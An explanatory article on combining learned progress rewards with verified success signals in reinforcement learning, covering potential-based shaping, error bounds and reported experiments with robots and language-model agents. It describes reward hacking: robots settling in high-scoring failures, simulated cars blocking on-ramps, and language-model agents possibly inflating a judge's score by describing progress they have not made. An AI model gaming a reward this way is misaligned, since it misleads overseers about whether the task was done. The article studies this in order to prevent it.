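# Anchoring learned progress rewards to verified task success

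## What is a progress reward, and what does it mean to anchor it to verified success?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen or a software repository, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it more often chooses actions that led to more reward. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy, and its return is the total reward from that attempt.

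*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies, used in the hope that an agent that maximises the proxy will also do what its designer intended. For a task with a clear end, the most trustworthy proxy is usually the success reward, written S, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. A success detector decides whether the task was completed, and it may be a simulator that checks where an object came to rest, a test suite that runs against a program, a trained model, or a person.

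Success rewards are reliable but can be very rare. A progress reward is given more often. Partway through a rollout, a learned model estimates how far the task has advanced, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the estimate. The estimate can be wrong, and the agent may then learn to raise it without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Many researchers therefore combine the two rewards and add a safeguard. The main question about any such safeguard is how much a wrong progress reward can still reduce true task success.

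### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

Many current training methods run a group of rollouts of the same task and compare each return with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the spread of returns in the group, is the rollout's advantage. The policy update uses this advantage instead of the raw reward, making a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every rollout in a group fails, all the returns and their average are 0, so every advantage is also 0. The policy then learns nothing from the group, despite the computation used to run it.

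Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, show how much this depends on the starting point. They trained a video-generation model to solve puzzles by drawing the solution frame by frame, with a rule-checking program as the success detector. Over 1,000 training steps with a success-only reward, the share of mazes the model solved rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured endpoints with paths that do not overlap, the model started at 2.4% and finished at 2.5%. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the contrast. Their groups held 16 rollouts. If each attempt succeeds independently 2.4% of the time, about 68% of groups contain no success at all, whereas at the maze's starting rate an all-fail group almost never occurs. (Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which makes the wasted share for FlowFree higher still.)

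In their main training run, Zhu and colleagues also gave partial credit for things like keeping the endpoints in place and filling the grid. Success reached 7.9% on FlowFree and 72.2% on Maze. The Maze result was no better than with the success-only reward, so the partial credit seems to have helped only where success was rare. It also depended on hand-written rules, which are seldom available for a robot in a kitchen.

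Language-model agents have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software repositories. Even after the engineers stabilized the run, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. According to the same account, a single reward at the end of each rollout also does not show which of its roughly ten turns of commands mattered. This difficulty, which researchers call the credit assignment problem, would remain even if successes were more common.

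A progress reward may not solve both problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods, one of them based on progress rewards, on a path-finding problem that the starting model never solved. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, and all four methods ended with zero success. On a smaller graph, where the model began at about 20% success, all the methods learned the task. The progress method estimated the value of an intermediate state by letting the policy continue from there several times and counting successes. If the policy never succeeds, that procedure probably gives every state a score of zero. To help a model that starts with no successes, a progress score has to use information from another source, such as human demonstrations.

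### How a model scores progress

A robot's progress model typically takes in the task instruction and either the current camera image or a short sequence of recent ones, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating progress is harder than detecting success, because the same image can mean different amounts of progress under different instructions or after different histories. For example, when a robot has several objects to put away, picking up the first looks almost exactly like picking up the second.

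The easiest way to train a progress model is to label each frame of a recorded successful attempt with the share of the time that has passed, which requires no hand annotation. A frame at time *t*, in an attempt that started at *t₀* and succeeded at *t₁*, gets the label (*t* − *t₀*)/(*t₁* − *t₀*). This assumes that progress rises steadily with time, but real attempts stall and go backwards. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper on its way from a table to a shelf and falls back. Progress after the drop is hard to quantify, but it is clearly lower than just before. A model trained only on elapsed time may still output a higher value. *Event2Reward* therefore adds real failed attempts to the training data, with annotations that mark which of two moments was further along but don't assign exact values.

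In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) divide the task into stages, fix the target score at 0 at the start and 1 at completion, and lower it during stretches that annotators have marked as errors. They also point out that when an image fits two stages equally well, a model that averages over the possibilities can report a value in between that is wrong for both.

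Some progress models estimate something other than how far the robot has got through the task. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines the intermediate reward as the probability of eventual success, given the rollout so far. The model in *π∗0.6* (2025) predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large negative value for attempts that fail. The three measures usually move together, but they can differ sharply when a robot gets most of the way and stops.

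With language models, the intermediate states are pieces of text. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, for example to a mathematics problem. A process reward model evaluates the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole trajectory, so a sound fourth line can earn credit even if the ninth contains a mistake (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models*).

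### Adding the two rewards

The basic combination is a weighted sum:

return = S + λP

Here P is the progress credit of the whole rollout, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ, the shaping coefficient, is its weight relative to a success reward of 1. The formula leaves open how P comes out of the many scores along the way. A designer can take the final score, average the scores over the rollout, or pay out each change in the score as it happens. (Nie and colleagues do the last of these, in a form known as potential-based shaping, which comes with a guarantee about the best policy.)

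For example, *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a progress model, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on about 27,000 robot episodes. Many of these were deliberate failures, with missed grasps, collisions and dropped objects, and the target score fell after each mishap. On held-out episodes, the model's score was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier model in the comparison. The error was much larger on recordings from real robots (0.259) than on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks (0.044).

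Fang and colleagues then used the model to fine-tune π₀, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The LIBERO simulator supplied the success signal. At each step *t* the reward was

*r*ₜ = 1.0 · *r*ₜ(simulator) + (*C*/*T*max) · *r*ₜ(model)

The policy acts in chunks of *C* = 5 steps, the model scores each chunk once between 0 and 1, and *T*max is the longest permitted episode. An episode has at most *T*max/*C* chunks, and each adds at most *C*/*T*max, so the progress rewards total at most about 1. In the notation above, λ is 1 and P is the average score over a full-length episode. Fang and colleagues chose the weight *C*/*T*max to keep accumulated progress comparable in scale to the reward for success.

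The baseline was trained the same way but with only the simulator's success signal. Adding the progress reward gave higher final success on two groups of LIBERO tasks, LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-10, and matched the baseline on LIBERO-Object, with 500 trials per test. Fang and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without final percentages, and describe them as often "competitive or improved". On a real robot arm, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each percentage comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes, and either could be due to luck.

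Nie and colleagues provide stronger evidence that combining a progress reward with a success reward can help. Across 40 LIBERO tasks, their progress reward raised the average success rate by 18.16 percentage points over training on success alone. On three precise insertion tasks with a real robot, half an hour of training brought the success rate to 60.0%, 36.7 points above the success-only baseline.

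These systems all keep verified success as the standard, which is what it means to anchor a progress reward. Fang and colleagues write of their real-robot experiments that "the completion signal anchors the task objective", while the model supplies feedback along the way. The progress term may help the policy reach rollouts in which S is 1, but it should not substitute for them, and a rollout with a high P and an S of 0 still counts as a failure.

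Training is also possible without an anchor. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random behaviour with a video model's progress score as the only reward, and the robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. When the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini provided the score instead, the robots reached that level on 7 and 5 tasks, respectively. In many of those failures, the model gave high scores even though the robot rarely succeeded, which Schroeder and colleagues could detect only because they measured true success separately.

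Including S in the sum anchors the reward to success only if λ is small enough. If λ were 3, a failed rollout with a P of 0.5 would return more than a successful one with a P of 0.1. With λ below 1, every successful rollout returns more than every failed one. But training uses averages over many uncertain attempts, and this ranking is less reliable for averages than for individual rollouts.

### A cup held above a shelf

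Suppose a robot arm must place a cup on a shelf, and the reward for success is 1. A progress model scores the state of the task from 0 to 1. P is its score for the last state of the rollout, and λ is 0.25. The model's one flaw is that it gives 0.9 when the arm holds the cup above the shelf and never releases it.

| What the arm does | S | P | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the cup on the shelf | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
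| Holds the cup above the shelf to the end | 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Never picks up the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flaw is realistic. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed rollouts under all the models they tested and found that scores often rewarded proximity or alignment even when the task was not completed. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) calls it a "semantic trap" when an agent settles in a high-scoring state instead of finishing the task.

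For training, the score matters as a forecast of success. An arm that never lets go of the cup has no chance of succeeding, so its score should be 0, not 0.9. A score of 0.9 is defensible as a measure of how much of the task is done, since the arm has reached, grasped, lifted and carried the cup and only has to let go.

The reward available from this flaw also depends on how the designer computes P. Under the LIBERO formula of Fang and colleagues, an arm that got the cup into position a fifth of the way through the episode and held it there until time ran out would collect 0.72 from the holding alone, compared with 0.225 in the example. Both are less than the reward for success, but a policy that usually drops the cup when it tries to let go may still collect more reward by holding on.

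Designers have four main ways to limit the harm from such an error. A cap limits how much the progress reward can contribute to one rollout. Annealing reduces λ to zero during training, so that the last stretch uses S alone. A gate gives the progress reward only if some condition holds, usually that the success detector accepts the result. Designers can also keep the progress reward out of the main objective and use it only to guide exploration or as a side objective.

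## Why not use a progress reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged?

The arm that holds the cup above the shelf collects a reward of 0.225 without ever succeeding. A designer can remove that reward without correcting the progress model, by rewarding changes in the model's score and subtracting those rewards at the end. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a reward of this kind does not change the set of best policies, a property called policy invariance.

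Their theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, chooses an action and moves to a state *s′*, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward at step *t* counts γᵗ times its face value. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds this amount to the reward for each step:

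F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any Φ, even a badly wrong one. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer can assume something more about the task, adding a reward of any other form may make an inferior policy the best one. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

### Why the payments cancel

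In a rollout of three steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + γ²[γΦ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₂*)] = γ³Φ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₀*)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For a rollout of any length *T*, this leaves γᵀΦ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s₀*). The policy can't change Φ(*s₀*), because it depends only on the starting state.

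The other term does depend on what the agent did. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, provided γ is below 1. Most robot and language-model tasks do end, and for these *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) adds the condition that the potential of every terminal state must be zero. This applies whether the rollout ends in success, failure or a timeout, and whatever score the progress model gives the last state.

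For the cup, let Φ be the model's score times the λ of 0.25, and let γ be 1. The potential Φ is 0 at the start and 0.225 when the arm holds the cup above the shelf, so the reward for moving the cup there is 0.225. If the arm then places the cup, the reward for the last step is 1 − 0.225 = 0.775, for a total of 1. If it instead holds the cup until time runs out, the reward for the last step is −0.225, for a total of 0.

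| What the arm does | S | Return if the final potential is kept | Return if the final potential is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the cup on the shelf | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Holds the cup above the shelf to the end | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Never picks up the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the final potential gives the same returns as the plain weighted sum S + λP. Whether the designer keeps it or sets it to zero matters when placing the cup is risky. Suppose letting go succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise drops the cup on the floor, which the model scores 0. If the designer keeps the final potential, letting go returns 1.25*p* on average and holding returns 0.225, so holding is better when *p* is below 0.18. With a final potential of zero, letting go is better at any *p* above 0.

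### How practice departs from the theorem

Setting the final potential to zero also removes much of what designers wanted from a progress reward. If several failed rollouts start from the same state, their added rewards all total −Φ(*s₀*). A method that compares whole rollouts then learns nothing from an all-fail group, just as with the success reward alone. Some designers therefore keep the final potential and give up the guarantee, as in Tev, a method that the section on caps takes up. (Methods that evaluate individual steps can still learn from the changes in potential along the way.)

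Other designers use the raw score as the reward at every step, instead of the change in score. If the arm received 0.225 for each step of holding the cup, five steps would give more total reward than placing it. The LIBERO formula of Fang and colleagues has this form, although its small weight limits the total.

A subtler mistake is to reward the change in Φ but leave out γ. *Robo-Dopamine* includes a proof that, if training discounts later rewards, rewarding Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) is equivalent to rewarding time spent in high-scoring states. In the cup example without γ, the arm gets 0.225 for lifting the cup into position and loses nothing by holding it there. With γ, the arm loses (1 − γ) × 0.225 for each further step of holding, and over an endless rollout these losses exactly cancel the initial reward.

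Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, used a learned potential that takes two camera images and a written goal as input. They state that the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it, since the images may not show the whole state, and suggest that a model with memory could restore the guarantee. However, the potentials cancel even without full information. Two situations that look the same get the same potential, and the amount added on entering a situation is still subtracted on leaving it. If the final potential is zero, the total added reward depends only on the first observation. Hidden information therefore probably harms the usefulness of individual rewards more than the ranking of policies.

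The potential can depend on what a language-model agent writes. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. A separate vision-language model, kept fixed during training, read the history of the rollout and picked the furthest milestone the agent had reached. The milestones came from one successful demonstration, and each had a score between 0 and 1. The history could include the agent's own reasoning, so an agent might raise its score by describing progress it had not made. A final potential of zero would cancel this gain, but Zhao and colleagues do not set it to zero.

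They also deliberately prevent the cancellation, so that two rollouts with the same result can earn different credit depending on how steadily they advanced. They compute changes in potential with γ = 0.99 but sum the rewards with a discount factor of 0.9405. They state that the result is not the classical policy-invariant construction.

Under their formula, the first step of a failed rollout can earn a higher return than the first step of a successful one. For example, if an agent reaches a score of 0.9 on its first step, then stalls there until a 30-step rollout ends in failure, the first step earns a return of about 0.77. If another agent scores 0 until it completes the task on step 30, its first step earns about 0.34, even with the success reward and the final potential included. Such a case needs a very misleading score, but the theorem is meant to make misleading scores harmless.

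Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found higher true success in all six combinations of model and environment they tried. Their baseline was GRPO, a common method that compares whole rollouts, using only the success reward. The gains over it ranged from 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points and averaged 5.08, with three training runs per combination. Success improved even though the scoring model picked the correct milestone only 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld. Some of the gain may come from their method also giving each step its own advantage instead of one for the whole rollout.

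### What a wrong potential does to training

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested the theorem's guarantee with potentials that were often wrong. They repeatedly asked a small vision-language model which of two images from a simulated robot task was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a potential with values from 0 to 0.9, set to zero in terminal states. They kept updating the potential during training, which the theory permits, and recalculated the stored rewards after each update.

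Across seven tasks, the model chose correctly only 47.7% to 75.3% of the time, while always picking the same position would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, it preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever image that was. On the two tasks where it did no better than chance, the potential still gave slightly better results than the success reward alone.

The same kind of learned score did more harm when Müller and Kudenko added it directly to the success reward, without taking differences. With five training runs per task, the raw score helped about as much as the potential in two of five tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. The model's mistakes created new incentives, and some runs settled on inferior policies.

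They then replaced the model with a program that had the correct answers and flipped a chosen share of them, and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. When most answers were wrong, the potential pushed the robot away from the goal, and learning was slow at first. Even with every answer wrong, the robot learned to open the door and eventually did better than with the success reward alone. This is good evidence for the theorem. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from making the robot move around more, rather than from information about progress. Better information began to help clearly at about 60% accuracy.

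Krack and colleagues tested their image-based potential on eight simulated tasks, training policies from scratch with a reliable success signal from the simulator. The reward model's training data included all eight tasks. The success reward alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window, but most needed either the learned potential or a hand-designed dense reward. None of the three methods solved the assembly task within one million steps.

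Policy-invariant shaping seemed to matter a great deal in *Robo-Dopamine*. On three real-robot tasks, the full system reached 85.0% success. Without this shaping it reached 41.3%, and the robot tended to stop in states that scored high but fell short of completion. However, the system also uses the same progress model to detect success, counting a task as complete when its score is at least 0.95. The theorem preserves the best policy for whatever success reward the designer supplies, even if that reward is wrong. If the cup model gave holding the cup above the shelf a score of 0.96 instead of 0.9, that would count as success, and the best policy under that reward could be to hold the cup there.

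*Robo-Dopamine*'s proof also assumes the task never ends, so discounting shrinks the final potential to zero. The proof does not cover any potential left over when a real rollout stops.

### A dense reward learned from verified outcomes

A progress reward can also preserve the best policy without being a difference of potentials, if the designer is willing to assume more about the task. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, take this route. They sort past rollouts into successes and failures and reward the agent for doing what it did in the successes:

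*r*(*s*, *a*) = S(*s*) + λ · clip(log[*w*⁺(*s*, *a*) / *w*⁻(*s*, *a*)])

Here *w*⁺ is how often successful rollouts took action *a* in state *s* at that step, *w*⁻ is the corresponding frequency for failed rollouts, and the clip keeps the logarithm between −*c* and *c*. Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy maximising this reward also maximises success, but only if each action always has the same result in a given state and the frequencies are exact counts.

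Once the agent is in a state from which it can no longer succeed, no successful rollout can have visited that state or any state after it, so every remaining step earns the minimum reward, −λ*c*. On a path that reaches success, each step earns at least that minimum, and the agent also receives 1 for succeeding. A path that leads to success therefore always earns more than a dead end, however misleading the rewards along the way. This argument fails if actions have uncertain results, because a risky state may lie on the path of many past successes, and the agent could collect high rewards there and still fail.

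Robots also rarely visit the same state twice, so in practice Tsao and colleagues estimate the ratio with a neural network. The network may give a high value to a state that no rollout has visited, where the counting rule would give the minimum. The clip offers little protection in that case, because *c* was 20 and λ was 0.05 in their main simulations, so the reward for a single step could in principle equal the reward for success.

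Their experiments show no sign that this reduced true success. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where the initial policies succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time, training with the reward raised average success above 80% and was faster than training with the success reward alone. On four tasks that π₀ initially completed 10% to 30% of the time, training needed about half as many steps to reach 90%. On a real robot arm, with a person judging success, the success rate passed 80% on all three tasks, measured over 20 rollouts at a time. With the success reward alone, two of the three did not improve. But the method needs successes to learn from. When Tsao and colleagues trained policies from scratch, they supplied 200 successful demonstrations.

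### An unchanged optimum and good learning

The theorem compares finished policies. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one, or find it quickly. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent given extra reward through a potential makes the same updates as an agent without that extra reward whose estimates start out raised by the potential. The potential is in effect a first guess, which experience can correct if the agent has enough time and visits the right states.

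The theorem holds for a potential of any size, but the size also affects learning. If Φ were 5 just before the goal, the reward for completing the task would be 1 − 5 = −4 on the last step. Success would still give the higher total reward, but an agent that had not yet learned the value of the whole sequence could easily learn to avoid the final move. Müller and Kudenko chose their limit of 0.9 so that reaching the goal always gives a positive reward.

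When invariant shaping works well, it should speed up training more than it raises final success. *Robo-Dopamine*'s simulations fit this pattern. Over ten tasks, final success was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with the success reward alone, but training with shaping took 395 rollouts instead of 560 to get most of the way to those rates. On eight real-robot tasks, the gap in final success was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the two systems also used different learning algorithms. Shaping doesn't always speed up training, either. In the experiments on HEPO, a training method described in a later section, invariant shaping did no better than training on success alone.

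## How do errors in a progress reward turn into bad behaviour?

Few of the systems described so far meet every condition for policy invariance, so errors in their progress rewards can change which policy is best. An agent may find a reward it can collect repeatedly, or it may stay in a failed state that looks nearly finished. A wrong reward can also lead exploration away from success, even if successful policies would still earn the most.

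### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalised for the rest. Under a potential of the kind that Ng and colleagues proposed, riding away would have cancelled the reward for approaching.

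The cup model has the same weakness if the designer rewards every rise in the score and ignores every fall. The arm then receives 0.225 each time it lifts the cup into position, and it can lower the cup and lift it again. Six lifts return 1.35, compared with 1.25 for placing the cup straight away. Language models can similarly repeat reasoning steps that a reward model scores highly, as the section on caps describes.

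### Settling in a failure that looks nearly finished

An agent can also exploit a high score without repeating anything, as the arm does when it holds the cup above the shelf. Progress models tend to overrate such failures partly because many learn mostly from successes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOMETER* that the policy also produces failures during reinforcement learning that are unlike those in the training data. Their model, RoboMeter, therefore learns from failed attempts as well. Given videos of two attempts, it predicts which one did the task better. Trained on over a million attempts, it was 32% better than earlier models, in relative terms, at distinguishing successful attempts from worse ones.

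The same error can occur partway through a task. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STDR, a system that divides a task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and moving an object, and gives a higher reward in later stages. The gripper often fills only a small part of the image, so a separate network must detect a stable grasp before the reward can advance. In tests on two tasks without this network, the reward advanced too early, and the robot often moved on to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

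### Leading exploration away from success

Suppose the shelf is behind a half-open door, and the arm has to draw back before it can reach around. A model that scores closeness to the shelf will lower its score as the arm draws back. A successful rollout would still earn the highest return, but until one occurs, S is 0 in every rollout and their returns differ only in the progress reward. Training then makes the detour less likely. If the share of rollouts that try the detour falls from 10% to 1%, the agent needs about ten times as many rollouts to find its first success by that route.

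A policy-invariant reward can also have this effect, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's door-opening test in which every answer was wrong. A shorter training run might have ended before the robot recovered.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

It might seem that a progress reward with only small errors could do only a little damage. To see how much, suppose the designer intends a reward *r*, but the agent trains on a reward *r̃* that differs from *r* by at most ε at every step. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π under *r*, and J̃(π) its average return under *r̃*. For any one policy, the two can differ by at most

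ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π\* be the best policy under *r*, and π̃ the best policy under *r̃*. Then

J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J̃(π\*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π\*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle inequality holds because π̃ is the best policy under *r̃*. The other two allow for errors that make π̃ look better than it is and π\* look worse, which gives the factor of 2. The best policy for the wrong reward therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

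With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 2. If success is worth 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the limit doesn't rule out a policy that never succeeds. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with the same discount factor, ε would have to be at most 0.0005. For a rollout of *T* steps without discounting, the same argument gives a limit of 2*T*ε, which reaches 1 after 50 steps if ε is 0.01.

A loss this large requires the errors to be at their limit on every step, raising the worse policy's reward and lowering the better one's. Independent random errors would mostly cancel over a long rollout, but a learned model's errors are less likely to, because the model gives similar images similar scores. While the arm holds the cup above the shelf, the image barely changes, so the error is nearly the same at every step. The bound also doesn't account for the form of the error, so it is too pessimistic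 about policy-invariant rewards.

A learned reward model may have no useful error bound ε. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the training reward can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Why a small average error guarantees less

Researchers usually report a model's average error on recorded attempts, such as the 0.081 for *DenseReward*. Suppose a model scores frames of a cup held above a shelf 0.9 too high and scores every other frame perfectly. If one recorded frame in a thousand shows the cup held there, the average error on the recordings is 0.0009. If a policy then learns to hold the cup there for nine-tenths of each rollout, the same model's average error on those rollouts is 0.81.

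Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this change. They start from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and require the training reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. They call the reward hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a substitute reward in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward depended on commuting times, but they trained the cars on average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway could move faster while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. In all five environments they tried,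 unrestricted training on the substitute reward led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved.

The definition of a hackable reward can miss large losses in success. Suppose a reference policy places the cup 5% of the time and training on success alone would raise this to 80%. A wrong progress reward that leaves the arm at 20% lowers success by 60 percentage points relative to training on success alone, but it is not hackable under this definition because the arm still does better than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and includes a proof that its repaired reward is not hackable, but that proof does not rule out this kind of loss.

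### What staying near a reference policy buys

If a reward is reliable only in familiar situations, one response is to keep the new policy close to those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

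true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. Each situation that the new policy visits has a ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits. χ² is the average of these ratios, minus 1.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.9 and the measured gain is one standard deviation. If the new policy visits its situations twice as often as the reference policy, on average, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.63 standard deviations. If it visits them ten times as often, χ² is 9 and the lower limit is −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen. An arm that spends all its time in a situation where the reference policy spent a thousandth of its time has a χ² of 999. The term to subtract is almost 14 standard deviations, so the lower limit is too low to be useful.

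Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method that subtracts a penalty for departing from the situations the reference policy visits. Developers of language models more often penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions, but in a long task, small changes in the actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

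Training with the χ² penalty on situations and actions together recovered about 84% of the possible improvement in the traffic simulator and 86% in the insulin simulator, but only 11% in a pandemic simulator. The possible improvement is the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, so a designer would need a way to measure true success to choose the strength equally well.

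Staying close to the reference policy also has a drawback when that policy rarely succeeds. The video model that began at 2.4% on FlowFree would have to finish puzzles more than 30 times as often to reach 80%. A tight limit on how far the model can move from its starting behaviour would prevent much of that improvement along with the reward hacking.

### How highly progress models score failures

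*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the rewards that several models gave to one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. To make the models comparable, it gives an attempt one point each time the model's progress estimate exceeds its previous highest value, then divides the failed attempt's total by the successful one's.

| Progress model | Reward for the failed attempt, as a share of the successful one's |
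|---|---|
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RoboMeter | 0.88 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.84 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| RARM | 0.50 |
| RARM without its confidence gate | about 1.89 |

RARM is the paper's own model, and VIP scores an image by its similarity to a picture of the goal. The comparison is one illustrative pair, so it can't show how often each model makes such errors. The scoring rule counts rises in the estimate regardless of their size, so an estimate that rises in many small steps scores higher than one that makes a single large jump. The rule also ignores falls, and some of the models might have shown the failure as a fall. Even a perfect model might give the failed attempt a fair amount of credit if the robot had completed some of the folds.

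A larger sample allows a more informative measure. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, use the high-progress failure rate, which is the share of rollouts with a final progress score above 0.8 that nevertheless failed:

high-progress failure rate = Pr(S = 0 | progress score > 0.8)

One study trained agents on artificial websites and compared three ways of scoring progress. The first rewarded visible activity, such as clicking and filling in forms. The second used a language model to judge the displayed pages. The third checked the website's database for conditions the task required, such as the correct item being in the cart. The database checks had a much lower high-progress failure rate than the other two methods. The language model estimated progress better than the activity score did, but it still overrated pages that looked right when the records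 behind them were wrong.

A rate above zero does not by itself prove that a score is wrong. If the score accurately forecasts success, up to a fifth of the rollouts that score just above 0.8 should fail. The rate also depends on which policy produced the rollouts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used partly trained policies, and further training against a flawed score could raise the rate.

The database checks made a good progress reward. On websites the agent had not seen in training, its success rate was 58.7% with the progress reward and 42.6% without it.

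### What the errors did to training

The cloth-folding comparison used finished recordings, but Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained robots with some of these rewards. They started from π₀ and gave each method up to 90 practice rollouts on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test rollouts after training.

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | RoboMeter reward | RARM reward |
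|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the container-passing task, RoboMeter's reward did worse than the success reward alone after 30, 60 and 90 practice rollouts, which is direct evidence that a progress reward can reduce true success. The final gap of nine successes is probably too large to be explained by luck in the test rollouts, but differences between training runs could account for some of it. The results also don't show whether the robot had settled into a high-scoring failure or the reward had steered it away from success. RoboMeter recognises failures better than earlier models, but that did not make it a safe reward for this task.

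RARM's reward gave the most successes on every task. Its largest gain over the success reward alone was in folding the shirt, where the robot almost never completed all three stages by chance. In simulation, Yang, Wang and colleagues combined each progress reward with a success reward and trained policies from scratch on nine tasks, with five runs each. RARM also had the best overall results in simulation.

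RARM needs one successful demonstration of the task, which it divides into overlapping five-frame clips. A network compares the robot's latest clip with all of them, and the best match's position in the demonstration becomes the progress estimate. If the match is too weak to pass a confidence gate, the estimate doesn't change. The robot gets a reward only when the estimate passes its previous highest value, so it can't get more by returning to a point it has already reached.

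### Why a model's confidence is not an independent check

In the cloth-folding pair, removing the confidence gate raised the failed attempt's share from 0.50 to about 1.89. Removing it also reduced performance in training on the two simulated tasks where Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this. They explain that failures often appear as weak matches to the demonstration, which a confidence gate can catch.

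The gate uses the same comparison score as the progress estimate. To set the gate's thresholds, the system compares the demonstration with itself, records the strongest match for each clip and subtracts a fixed allowance of 0.5. If the network mistakes a failed state for a later part of the demonstration and gives it a high score, that score raises the progress estimate and opens the gate.

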